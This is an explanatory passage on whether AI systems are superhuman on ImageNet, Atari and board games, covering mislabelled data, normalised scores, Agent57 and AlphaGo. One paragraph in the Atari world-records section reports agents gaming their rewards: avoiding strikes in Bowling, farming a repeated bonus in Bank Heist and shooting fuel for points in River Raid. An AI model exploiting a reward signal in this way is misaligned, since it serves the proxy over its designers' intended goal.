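This is much better evidence for a superhuman score than the 2015 result. The human score comes from the best of five well-prepared people, and both sides had one guess. The lead of 12 images is a little less than twice its typical sampling error, so it is probably real but not certain. It comes entirely from images of living things, as the person was ahead by about one image on objects. The comparison covers only the old photographs, where networks had already matched people in 2020, and not the new ones, where networks had been well behind.

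Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 images on which at least three of four strong networks made a major mistake. CoCa, which held the record for top-1 accuracy in 2022, classified 42 of them correctly. The researchers chose images that networks tend to misclassify, so the score doesn't measure general accuracy, but it shows that CoCa still made obvious mistakes.

### How many labels are wrong

In 2014, the ImageNet organisers estimated that 0.3% of the labels were wrong, after finding five errors in 1,500 test images. An earlier independent check of 80 classes from the wider ImageNet collection gave the same rate. In 2026, Volkov and colleagues estimated that about 12% of the validation images were mislabelled. About 8% show objects from the 1,000 classes but not the one on the label, and another 3.8% show nothing from any of the classes.

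The gap probably arose mainly because the early checkers judged only the existing label, as the crowdworkers had judged one proposed class. A checker who does this will accept any plausible label. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) give the example of a feather boa labelled "quill", which seems reasonable until someone offers the alternative. They therefore showed their raters up to eight candidate labels at once.

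Some errors also take expertise to notice. One validation image has the label "Saharan horned viper" but shows a sidewinder, a very similar American snake. Volkov and colleagues confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The 2014 team knew that their crowdworkers sometimes confused similar species, and accepted these errors so that they could label so many images on a reasonable budget.

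The 12% figure is uncertain. The seven annotators were not wildlife experts, and in a trial on difficult images they adopted an AI model's answer in about half the cases where it had disagreed with them. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the new labels with those of Beyer and colleagues. Under slightly stricter rules, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to the new labels, and 15.7% according to those of Beyer and colleagues. The two sets agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images. It seems safe to say that at least a tenth of the original labels are wrong, but it is less certain which ones.

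Estimates of the share of images with several valid labels vary even more, from 14.9% in the labels of Beyer and colleagues to 33.3% in those of Volkov and colleagues. The estimate depends on how hard the annotators look for small objects in the background.

Because of these errors, an answer marked wrong may be correct. Guo tested 66 networks trained on ImageNet's labels and found 1,892 validation images that all of them were marked wrong on. Among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% had a correct label and showed a single kind of object.

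### Learning the dataset's habits

There is good evidence that the strongest networks gain some of their points by reproducing the dataset's errors and other habits.

Beyer and colleagues graded the original labels as if they were a network's answers. The labels matched the raters' judgements 90.0% of the time, while two networks from 2019 and 2020, Noisy Student and BiT-L, reached 90.5%. The networks had therefore become slightly more accurate at identifying the content of a picture than the labels used to score them. Some candidate labels came from BiT-L's predictions, which may have favoured it, but none came from Noisy Student's.

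Recent gains carried over less well to the new labels. Each extra point on the original labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the networks, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

A further test by Beyer and colleagues helps explain this. Most photographs labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are all ImageNet classes. A system that recognised everything in the picture but knew nothing about how the dataset was made would have to pick one of the valid labels at random, and would match the official one about 30% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time. Better recognition cannot explain the difference, because all the valid labels were correct.

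The official label usually comes from the search that found the photograph, and a picture found by searching for "desktop computer" probably looks a little different from one found by searching for "monitor". A network can learn such differences from a million examples. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, likewise found that leading networks exploit biases from the way ImageNet was put together. Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 photographs that appear in both the training and the validation set with a different label in each, which shows how arbitrary the choice of label can be.

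Researchers can use the 2026 labels to check newer models. In the table, the supervised networks were trained on ImageNet's original labels, while SigLIP 2 was trained on captioned images. Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4 are language models that also accept images. The last two columns, calculated from the results of Volkov and colleagues, give accuracy on the new labels for images whose original label was right and for those whose original label was wrong.

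| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | Original label right | Original label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.3% | 91.4% | 97% | 34% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Supervised | 89.8% | 90.5% | 96% | 35% |
| SigLIP 2 | Image and text | 86.7% | 89.0% | 94% | 40% |
| Qwen3-VL | Language model | 71.0% | 77.0% | 80% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | Language model | 72.5% | 77.6% | 81% | 44% |

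EVA-02 leads GPT-5.4 by 16 points on images whose original label was right and trails it by 10 on images whose label was wrong. Greater difficulty in the second group should lower all the scores, but it would not obviously reverse their order.

EVA-02 repeated the wrong label on an estimated third of the 4,150 images in the last column. Relabelling gave it credit for about 1,400 images on which it had correctly named an object and the original label was wrong, but its total rose by only 0.05 points, or about 24 images. It must therefore have lost credit on nearly 1,400 other images, where its answer had matched a wrong label.

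Some of these matches are surely honest mistakes, since a crowdworker and a network can both misidentify the same snake. The comparison may also slightly favour language models, because the annotators saw suggestions from such models while checking their work. But together with the desktop computer example, the results suggest that part of a top ImageNet score reflects knowledge of ImageNet itself. When two networks score around 91%, the higher-scoring one may just be better at predicting the original labels.

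### Which claim holds today

The best networks have probably outperformed the best-prepared people on the 1,000-class test since 2022, because they are better at identifying breeds and species. The claim that machines recognise objects better than people was wrong in 2015, when trained labellers were well ahead, and still wrong for unfamiliar photographs in 2020.

The broader claim is harder to judge for current models. GPT-5.4 scored 77.6%, which is lower than the human scores but not comparable with them. GPT-5.4 had to name the object in its own words, and a program then matched its answer to the closest class name, while the human annotators could see the list of classes. GPT-5.4 may therefore have been marked wrong for correct answers that were too general.

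Newer models still have some of GoogLeNet's weaknesses, but to a lesser degree. Among images that show a single class, GPT-5.4 is about 2 points less accurate on toys, drawings and other likenesses, while EfficientNetV2, a supervised network, is almost 10 points less accurate. When recognising the object requires reading text in the picture, GPT-5.4 is 9 points more accurate than usual and EfficientNetV2 is almost 7 points less accurate. EVA-02 depends heavily on the surrounding scene, and its accuracy falls from 91% to 58% when it is given only a tight crop around each object. Volkov and colleagues did not test people on these crops, many of which are tiny, so the drop does not show that a person would do better.

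Direct comparisons between models and people now mostly use questions about pictures instead of lists of classes. In tests by Kang and colleagues, most models still did worse than people who had unlimited time.

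## Atari games and the human-normalised score

The usual human baseline for Atari games, like the best-known one for ImageNet, originated with one person, a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours. In 2015, DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, matched this tester across 49 games with DQN. In 2020, its Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games of an extended set. Whether Agent57 is superhuman at Atari depends on how good the human players were and how researchers combine scores from very different games.

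### How DQN learned from the screen

Earlier Atari programs had mostly worked from features that engineers designed by hand. DQN (deep Q-network) first appeared in December 2013, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues. Its convolutional network received only the pixels, the changes in the score, a signal when the game ended and the list of possible actions.

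The program shrinks each screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels and feeds the network the latest four screens, since a single image does not show which way a ball is moving. The network has one output for each of the game's 4 to 18 joystick actions. Each output estimates a Q-value, the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. An agent that knew the true Q-values could play perfectly by always choosing the action with the highest one.

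Nobody knows the true Q-values, so the training program has to build its targets from the agent's own experience. It uses the fact that, leaving chance aside, true Q-values satisfy

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where s stands for the recent screens, a for the action, r for the reward that follows and s′ for the next screens. The maximum runs over all possible next actions a′, and DQN uses γ = 0.99.

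Suppose that in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the network gives the action "right" a value of 3.1. The agent moves right, the ball breaks a brick for a reward of 1, and the network's highest value for the next screen is 2.8. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 2.8 = 3.77, so the training program adjusts the weights to move the value of "right" from 3.1 towards 3.77. Over millions of steps, the values of earlier actions come to reflect the later rewards they led to.

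This method, Q-learning, was over twenty years old. In the 1990s a program called TD-Gammon had used a similar method with a neural network and reached a superhuman level at backgammon. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers were less successful. Researchers also found that Q-learning with a neural network could be unstable, with its estimates becoming less and less accurate, so most of them used simpler linear functions instead. DQN kept the neural network and used two techniques to keep training stable.

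The first is a replay memory, which stores the most recent million steps. The training program draws random samples from this memory instead of learning from each step as it happens. Without random sampling, the agent would train on runs of nearly identical screens, and an agent that currently mostly moves left would train almost entirely on what happens on the left of the screen. Sampling from the memory mixes old and new situations and lets each step contribute to many updates. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely when the team switched the memory off.

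*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the second device. An update that raises the Q-value for one screen tends to raise it for the next, very similar screen too. That raises the target, which leads to another increase, and the values can diverge. DQN therefore calculates its targets with an older copy of the network, called the target network, and updates this copy only at fixed intervals.

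The agent also needs to try different actions, so at first it acts entirely at random, and the share of random actions falls to 10% over the first million frames. During training, the program replaces every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so that the same settings work in games with very different scoring. As a result, the agent cannot tell a small reward from a large one.

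The team tuned its settings on five of the 49 games and then used them for all 49, but trained a new network for each game. Each network learned from 50 million frames, which corresponds to about 38 days of play at normal speed because DQN looked at only every fourth frame. In Breakout, DQN learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and send the ball behind the bricks, where the ball destroys many of them without further help. DQN learned almost nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to explore a labyrinth for a long time before earning any points.

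### The human tester and the normalised score

The tester used the same emulator (a program that imitates the console) as DQN, at normal speed and without sound, and could not pause, save or reload. After around two hours of practice on a game, the tester played about 20 rounds of at most five minutes each, and the average score became the human baseline. DQN played 30 rounds with the same time limit. It could change its action 15 times a second, while Mnih and colleagues consider about ten times a second the fastest a person can press the fire button.

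The conditions were therefore fairly even, apart from the amount of practice. The tester's two hours were enough to learn how a game works, but keen players practise for far longer. Toromanoff and colleagues call the result a beginner baseline, which is fair even though the tester played games for a living.

Atari games score in very different units. A game of Pong ends between −21 and 21, while other games run into the hundreds of thousands. Researchers put them on one scale with the human-normalised score:

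human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play scores 0% and the human baseline scores 100%. The table applies this formula to the results of the 2013 paper, which used an expert player's median score after about two hours of play as its human baseline.

| Game | Random | DQN | Human | DQN, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
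| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

This DQN's mean score in the last column is 143%, which is superhuman, but the mean is that high mostly because of Breakout. The DQN scored below the human on four of the seven games, three of them by a wide margin, and its median score is 53%. Capping each score at 100% before averaging lowers the mean to 54%.

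The 2015 paper counted DQN as human-level on a game if it scored at least 75%, meaning that its lead over random play was at least three quarters of the tester's. DQN met this threshold on 29 of the 49 games, which is the basis for "human-level" in the paper's title.

The normalised score also depends heavily on the choice of human score. DQN scored 20 at Pong, which is close to the maximum. The human in the 2013 paper scored −3, which gives DQN a normalised score of 232%. Researchers now use a human reference score of 14.6, which would give the same DQN score a normalised value of about 115%.

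In some games the scale leaves almost no room above the human. Skiing, a downhill race, has a random score of −17,098.1, a human score of −4,336.9 and a best possible score of −3,272. Perfect play therefore earns

(−3,272 + 17,098.1) / (−4,336.9 + 17,098.1) = 13,826.1 / 12,761.2 ≈ 108%

In Beam Rider, a shooting game, DeepMind's MuZero had a human-normalised score of 27,469%. Skiing was not among the 49 games tested in 2015, so its human score must come from a separate test in which the human played much better. Because the human scores differ in this way, a normalised score of 108% can mean perfect play in one game and mediocre play in another.

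### How Agent57 beat the baseline on all 57 games

By 2019, the best agents beat the human baseline on just over 50 of the 57 games, but often learned nothing on the rest. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) identified two difficulties in these games. In some, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, an agent may need hundreds of actions to reach its first reward, and random actions almost never get that far. In others, rewards come long after the actions that affect them. In Skiing, missing a gate carries a five-second penalty, but it is applied only at the end of the run, so the agent has to work out which of its many actions caused it.

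For the first difficulty, Agent57 adds a reward for novelty to the reward from the game:

total reward = game reward + β × novelty reward

The novelty reward has two factors. The first depends on how much the current screen differs from a memory of screens from the same round, and it shrinks quickly as the agent revisits places. The second, which ranges from 1 to 5, depends on how unfamiliar the screen is relative to everything the agent has seen in training, and it fades slowly over many rounds. Together they give the agent something to learn from even when the game's own score does not change.

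β sets how much weight the agent gives to novelty. A high β suits a labyrinth, but in a simple shooting game it distracts the agent from scoring. The discount γ raises a similar problem. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for less than a ten-thousandth of its value, so the result of a ski run hardly affects what the agent learns about the first turns. With γ = 0.9999, the same reward keeps about 90% of its value, but training becomes less stable because the agent has to predict a long and uncertain future.

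Agent57 therefore learns a family of 32 policies (rules for choosing actions), each with its own β and γ. Before every round, a controller picks which policy will play. It usually picks policies that have recently earned the highest game scores, ignoring novelty. It also picks at random fairly often, since a policy that was useless early on may become useful later. In Skiing, the controller soon settled on policies with a high γ. In Beam Rider, it mostly chose policies that explore at first, and later moved to ones that concentrate on the score.

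R2D2, an earlier agent, beat the human baseline on Skiing when the team fixed the discount factor γ at 0.9999, but the same setting made it very unstable across the full set of games. One fixed γ was unlikely to work everywhere, so the controller let the same program use different values in different games.

Agent57 also uses separate networks to predict the game reward and the novelty reward, whereas its predecessor, Never Give Up (NGU), used one network for both. The team tested this change in an empty room containing a single coin, where taking the coin earns a point and ends the round. A policy that seeks points should go straight to the coin, while one that seeks novelty should avoid it and wander about. NGU's point-seeking policy got worse at fetching the coin as the weight on novelty increased. Separate networks largely solved this problem, and they also raised the score in Surround,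 a game with a similar conflict, from about the level of random play to nearly the maximum.

Agent57 passed the baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames. Games that are hard to explore, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, took longer. Skiing came last, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play at normal speed.

### What the averages hide

Badia and colleagues compare Agent57 with earlier agents using several kinds of average. The capped human-normalised score counts scores above 100% as 100% and scores below 0% as 0%. MuZero plans ahead with a learned model of the game. "R2D2 with controller" is a variant of R2D2 that chooses among policies, as Agent57 does, but has no novelty reward.

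| | Agent57 | R2D2 with controller | NGU | R2D2 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games above the human baseline | 57 | 54 | 51 | 52 | 51 |
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,462% | 3,422% | 4,622% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,358% | 1,360% | 1,936% | 2,382% |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 93% | 64% | 50% | 0.03% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 96.9% | 95.1% | 94.3% | 89.9% |

MuZero has the highest mean and the lowest capped mean. Its Beam Rider score of 27,469% adds about 482 percentage points to the mean over 57 games, whereas going from random to perfect play in Skiing would add less than 2. A developer who wanted a high mean would do better to raise an agent's score in a shooting game it already plays at a superhuman level than to work on Skiing or Montezuma's Revenge.

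An agent can raise its capped mean only by improving on games where it scores below the human baseline. The capped mean also reflects how far below the baseline those scores are. MuZero and NGU both beat the baseline on 51 games, but their capped means imply that MuZero averaged about 4% on the other six, and NGU about 53%. In Venture, for example, MuZero did no better than random play.

However, capping treats every score above 100% as the same, so the capped mean cannot distinguish an agent that barely beats a human with two hours of practice from one that plays perfectly. Fan (2021) makes this objection in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* and also criticises the median, because a developer can raise it by tuning an agent on the few games near the middle of the ranking. The safest summary is probably the number of games above the baseline together with a low percentile,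 because an exceptional result in one game cannot raise either by much.

The comparison is also uneven because Agent57 trained on 90 billion frames per game and MuZero on 20 billion, according to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022). The paper's recalculation gives MuZero a lower mean of 4,998% and a capped mean of 87%, but the contrast between the two agents remains. More training alone would probably not have raised MuZero's scores much in games where it had learned almost nothing after 20 billion frames.

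### World records as a baseline

Even an agent that scores above 100% on every game may fall far short of the best human players. In 2019, the year before Agent57, Toromanoff and colleagues collected world records for 58 Atari games. On the human-normalised scale, the records have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. The team concluded that it was misleading to call an agent superhuman for beating the usual human baseline.

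Rainbow, a 2017 agent that combines DQN with six improvements, had a median score of about 200% on the usual scale, but only 4.2% when the world record replaced the human score in the formula. This means that in half of the games, Rainbow closed at most 4.2% of the gap between a random player's score and the record. It beat the record in two games.

Part of this gap comes from different time limits. Players set Atari records over several hours, while Rainbow had 30 minutes per round. In easy games such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, the score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. Longer rounds can also inflate agents' human-normalised scores. The 2015 tester's rounds lasted at most five minutes, while most later agents, including Agent57, could play for 30, and that difference alone can multiply a score by six.

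The time limit does not explain most of Rainbow's shortfall. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained it under stricter conditions, in which the emulator ignored a quarter of its choices and repeated the previous action instead. This prevents an agent from succeeding by memorising a fixed sequence of moves. Rainbow's median was 2.6% of the records with a 30-minute limit and 2.8% with practically no limit. More time helped in a few games, but in the typical game Rainbow did not play well enough to use it.

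In their Bowling example, the agent learned to avoid strikes. Ten strikes in a row earn a single reward of 300, which training had reduced to 1, so knocking the pins down one by one earned more. In Bank Heist, the agent learned that a bonus reappeared whenever it changed level, and collected the same one repeatedly until time ran out. In River Raid, where a human player would know from the start what fuel is for, the agent shot fuel containers for points instead of collecting them, and soon ran out of fuel.

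The Agent57 paper concedes much of this. Badia and colleagues write that the human baseline may underestimate what people can achieve, and that all current agents are far from optimal play in some games. They defend the baseline as a standard of "reasonable performance", which an agent meant to be general should first reach in every game. This is a good reason to use the baseline to measure breadth, because an agent that scores 0% on Venture has a serious gap in its abilities, whatever it scores on Beam Rider. But Agent57's scores show only that it beats a person with about two hours' practice at every game, which is a much weaker claim than that it plays better than people in general.

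Later teams aimed directly at breaking the records. *GDI* (Fan, Xiao and Huang, 2021) presented an agent of the same name that adjusts during training which kinds of behaviour it uses to collect experience. It broke 22 of the 57 records. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) reports that GDI's successor, LBC, which blends several learned policies into a single behaviour, broke 24. No agent has so far combined that many records with scores above the ordinary human baseline in every game. LBC's mean human-normalised score was 10,078%, about twice Agent57's, but it stayed below the baseline in a few games, including Pitfall! and Skiing.

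Changing the baseline does not fix the problem with the mean. Fan calculates that Agent57 averages 126% of the world record and GDI 154%, but at least 35 of the 57 records remained unbroken. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that no agent had reached 80% of the best human scores on average. Both averages can be correct only if the second limits the influence of games where agents far exceed the record, for example by capping each score.

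### How much play the agents need

The table converts the training in each game into time at the console's normal speed of 60 frames a second.

| Player | Frames per game | Time at normal speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tester | 0.4 million | 2 hours | Sets the 100% level |
| DQN (2015) | 200 million | 38 days | 75% or more on 29 of 49 games |
| Agent57 (2020) | Up to 78 billion | 41 years | Above the baseline on all 57 games |
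| GDI (2021) | 200 million | 38 days | 22 world records |
| MEME (2022) | Up to 390 million | 75 days | Above the baseline on all 57 games |
| LBC (2023) | 1 billion | 193 days | 24 world records |

MEME, a revision of Agent57 by Kapturowski and colleagues, beat the same baseline on all 57 games with a two-hundredth of the experience Agent57 needed. The reduction was smallest in Road Runner, where MEME needed a ninth as many frames, and largest in Skiing, where it needed about a seven-hundredth as many.

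Much of the gain came from changing how the agent uses its target network, which is an older copy of the current network. The old copy keeps learning stable but slows it down, because a rare reward affects the targets only after the program has updated the copy. MEME calculates its targets with the current network instead. To keep learning stable, it skips an update if the current estimate is already far from the old copy's and the update would push it further away. When the team removed this mechanism and went back to the old targets, performance fell more than after any other change they tested. MEME also trains all 32 policies on each piece of experience, while Agent57 trained only the policy that had collected it.

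One weakness of the result is that the team tuned MEME's settings on eight games, including Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Skiing and Solaris. These are some of the hardest of the 57 games, and success on the full set depends on them. A fair test of generality, in line with the original plan for the Arcade Learning Environment, would have kept some of the hardest games out of tuning. MEME got similar results when the emulator randomly repeated actions, so it had probably not just memorised sequences of moves.

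Other researchers fix the amount of practice and compare the scores. The Atari 100k benchmark, which usually covers 26 games, allows 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours of play. This roughly matches the human tester's practice. In 2021 EfficientZero, an agent based on MuZero, reached a median of 109% and a mean of 194%, so a machine could by then do about as well as the human in a typical game after about as much practice. Kapturowski and colleagues object that allowing so little practice encourages researchers to concentrate on games that are easy to explore. The usual 26 games do leave out Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Venture and Skiing.

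Comparing hours of practice also puts DQN at a disadvantage in one respect. The tester had years of experience with the world and other games, and already knew that ladders are for climbing and skulls are dangerous, while DQN started with random weights. The gap between two hours and 38 days therefore reflects this prior knowledge as well as learning speed, and nobody has cleanly separated the two. The comparison is harder still for the world records, because there is no measurement of how long the record holders practised.

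### Atari in 2025 and 2026

The old human scores are still in use. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) and *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both normalise their results with reference scores that they trace to the 2015 paper. This keeps new results comparable with old ones, but 100% is still the score of a player with about two hours' practice.

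All the record-breaking agents described above learn each game separately. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network DQN trained on one game could not play another well. The scores therefore show that the training method is general, not that any single trained agent is. Single networks that play many games have performed much less evenly across them. JAT, a model trained on a wide range of tasks, scores 772% on Boxing but 17% on Alien and 2% on Beam Rider, according to *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

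The newest use of Atari games is to test general-purpose models not specially trained on them. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) tested models including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 fast games. Each model received written rules, the current screen, a short history of earlier screens and actions, and a message whenever it gained or lost points. It then chose up to ten actions at a time. The game paused while the model chose, so slow responses did not count against it. Each model played ten 30-second rounds of each game.

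Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did best among these models, and random play came near the bottom. But specialised agents, each trained by reinforcement learning on a single game, were available for 16 of the games and came first in 14 of them. The general models often misjudged which way an object was moving. When they received the full history of a game, some kept repeating old sequences of actions even though the screen had changed.

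The models were several months old by then, and newer ones may do better. Each side also had an advantage, since the specialised agents had trained at length on the same games and the general models had time to think between moves. Fu and colleagues excluded games in which points are rare, so the comparison omits Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing, and the 30-second rounds reveal little about long-term planning. The test measures quick reaction to moving objects, which DQN had learned well enough by 2013 to beat a human at Breakout and Pong.

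## Go, chess and shogi: stronger than any human, yet beatable

By 2017, programs had beaten the world's best professionals at both chess and Go under match conditions, a test they did not face on ImageNet or Atari. The claim of superhuman play is therefore much better supported in these games than in most other fields. Yet researchers later beat some of the strongest Go programs with a strategy that loses to ordinary amateurs.

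### Why Deep Blue's method failed at Go

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Six games were too few to settle who was the better player, and there was no rematch, but later chess programs were clearly stronger than any human.

Deep Blue examined its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. At some depth it stopped and applied an evaluation function, a formula that uses the pieces and their placement to estimate which side is ahead. It then worked backwards from these estimates, assuming that each side would choose its best move.

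If every position allows b moves, a search that looks d moves ahead covers about b^d positions. Chess programs reduce this number with alpha-beta pruning. Once the program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies to that move. If it examines the best moves first, it needs to search only about b^(d/2) positions.

Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves and a typical Go position about 250. With ideal pruning, a search of 36 billion positions reaches almost 14 moves ahead in chess and almost 9 in Go, counting both sides' moves.

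Looking nine moves ahead would still be useful if the program could judge the positions it reached, but the rules of Go make this hard. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to enclose territory. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*). A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board.

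In Go, a group of stones is "alive" if the opponent cannot capture it, which may depend on a sequence of dozens of moves or on stones on the other side of the board. A search that stops after nine moves usually ends in positions where neither player has captured anything and several groups may or may not survive.

In 2012, Go programs judged positions by playing partly random games instead of using an evaluation function. These games were part of a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which the French programmer Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006. The method devotes more time to moves that have done well so far. It brought programs to the level of strong amateurs, but random games are a crude way to judge a position.

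### One move of AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. The policy network gives every legal move a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few of them. The value network estimates who will win from a given position.

DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong players in about 30 million positions from games on an internet server. It predicted the player's move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then improved through self-play. It played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to repeat moves from games it won.

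The self-play games also supplied the training data for the value network. At first, the team trained it on every position from complete games. Successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. The team solved this by generating 30 million separate games and taking one position from each.

To choose a move, AlphaGo follows a path from the current position down the tree of continuations it has built so far. At each step it takes the move with the highest value of

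Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

where Q is the average evaluation of the positions this move has led to, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of times the search has tried the move, T is the number of times it has tried all the moves in that position together, and c is a constant. Here is a made-up example with c = 1 and T = 100:

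| Move | P | N | Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.20 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The search tries B next because B has done better than A and has had fewer tries. C gets its first try only after several hundred more tries, when √T has grown enough to offset C's low probability.

When the path reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways. The value network estimates the outcome, and a much faster, weaker policy plays the game to the end. The program averages the two results and uses this number to update Q and N for every move along the path. When its time is up, it plays the move it has tried most often rather than the one with the highest average, because a high average from a few tries may be luck.

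DeepMind used the policy network trained only on human games for AlphaGo's search. The self-play version played better on its own, but AlphaGo did worse with it, probably because human players consider a wider range of moves.

### The matches with Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

In October 2015 AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional on a scale that rises to 9 dan. It won only three of the five informal games they played with less thinking time.

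In March 2016 in Seoul, AlphaGo won 4–1 against Lee Sedol, a far stronger opponent with many international titles. The second game became famous for AlphaGo's move 37. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of DeepMind, who recalled that the move was so unusual that players suspected an operator's mistake. Players learn to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. According to DeepMind, the policy network put the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000, so the search must have favored the move despite the network's low estimate.

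Lee won the fourth game with a surprising 78th move. AlphaGo responded badly, but its estimated chance of winning stayed at around 70% for several more moves before it fell sharply. This was an early sign that a program could play at the highest level and yet seriously misjudge an unfamiliar position.

If AlphaGo and Lee had been equally strong, AlphaGo would have had about a 19% chance of winning at least four of the five games, so the match alone was only moderate evidence that AlphaGo was better. Later results were much stronger evidence. Around New Year 2017, a new version won 60 fast online games against leading professionals without losing any. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then first in the world rankings, 3–0. It won the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but that doesn't mean the game was close, because AlphaGo was trained to win regardless of the margin.

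### What each successor removed

DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition and worked on simplifying the method. Each new program used less human input than the one before it.

| Program | First presented | What DeepMind removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | Human games | Beat the version that had played Lee Sedol 100–0 |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | Design specific to Go | Beat leading programs at chess and shogi, and AlphaGo Zero at Go |
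| MuZero | November 2019 | The rules, during the search | Matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go |

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only through self-play. It used a single network with two outputs, move probabilities p and an estimated result v, and no longer played out random games. After each self-play game, training reduced

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

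where z is the actual result and π is the share of its tries that the search gave to each move (the full formula also has a term that keeps the weights small). The first part teaches the network to predict who wins. The second teaches it to suggest directly the moves that it would otherwise find only by searching. Because the search plays better than the network does alone, the network always has a stronger player to imitate, and a better network in turn makes the search stronger.

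The version that won 100–0 had trained for three days. A larger one trained for 40 days and won 89 games to 11 against the version that had played Ke Jie. Silver, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, says AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, then dropped some of them for new ones that professionals now study.

AlphaGo Zero still relied on some special features of Go. For example, a Go position keeps its value when rotated or reflected, so each position could serve as eight training examples. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns move in only one direction. AlphaZero dropped this trick and also allowed for draws. DeepMind used the same method to train separate networks for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board.

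AlphaZero used the rules of the game to work out the board after each move in its search, whereas MuZero learned a substitute for them. One part of MuZero's network turns the position into a list of numbers, a second calculates a new list from the old one and a move, and a third calculates move probabilities and a value from the list. The numbers don't have to describe the board, as long as they lead to good predictions. This also made the method usable for Atari games, where the program isn't given rules to search with. MuZero still relied on the game software for the legal moves in the actual position and the result at the end.

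None of these successors played an official match against a person. The evidence that they are superhuman is that they beat or matched programs that had beaten the best humans.

### The disputed match with Stockfish

AlphaZero played a chess match against Stockfish, a free program that was among the strongest in the world and relied on fast search with a hand-designed evaluation function. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

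Chess programmers, including one of Stockfish's creators, objected to the conditions. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not spend extra time on difficult positions as it normally would. It had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, very little for the 64 processor threads it ran on. It was a version from the previous year and had no library of opening moves. The hardware was also hard to compare, since AlphaZero ran on Google's own chips for neural networks.

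DeepMind published the results of a second match between AlphaZero and Stockfish in December 2018. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move and could divide its time freely. Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won shorter matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening library.

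The criticism seems to have been partly right. AlphaZero's score, counting draws as half a point, fell from 64% in the first match to 57% in the second, although other differences between the matches may have contributed. But AlphaZero won both matches, and only the objection about hardware remained. Its advantage did not last, as Stockfish added a small neural network to its evaluation function in 2020 and became much stronger.

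### What an Elo rating measures

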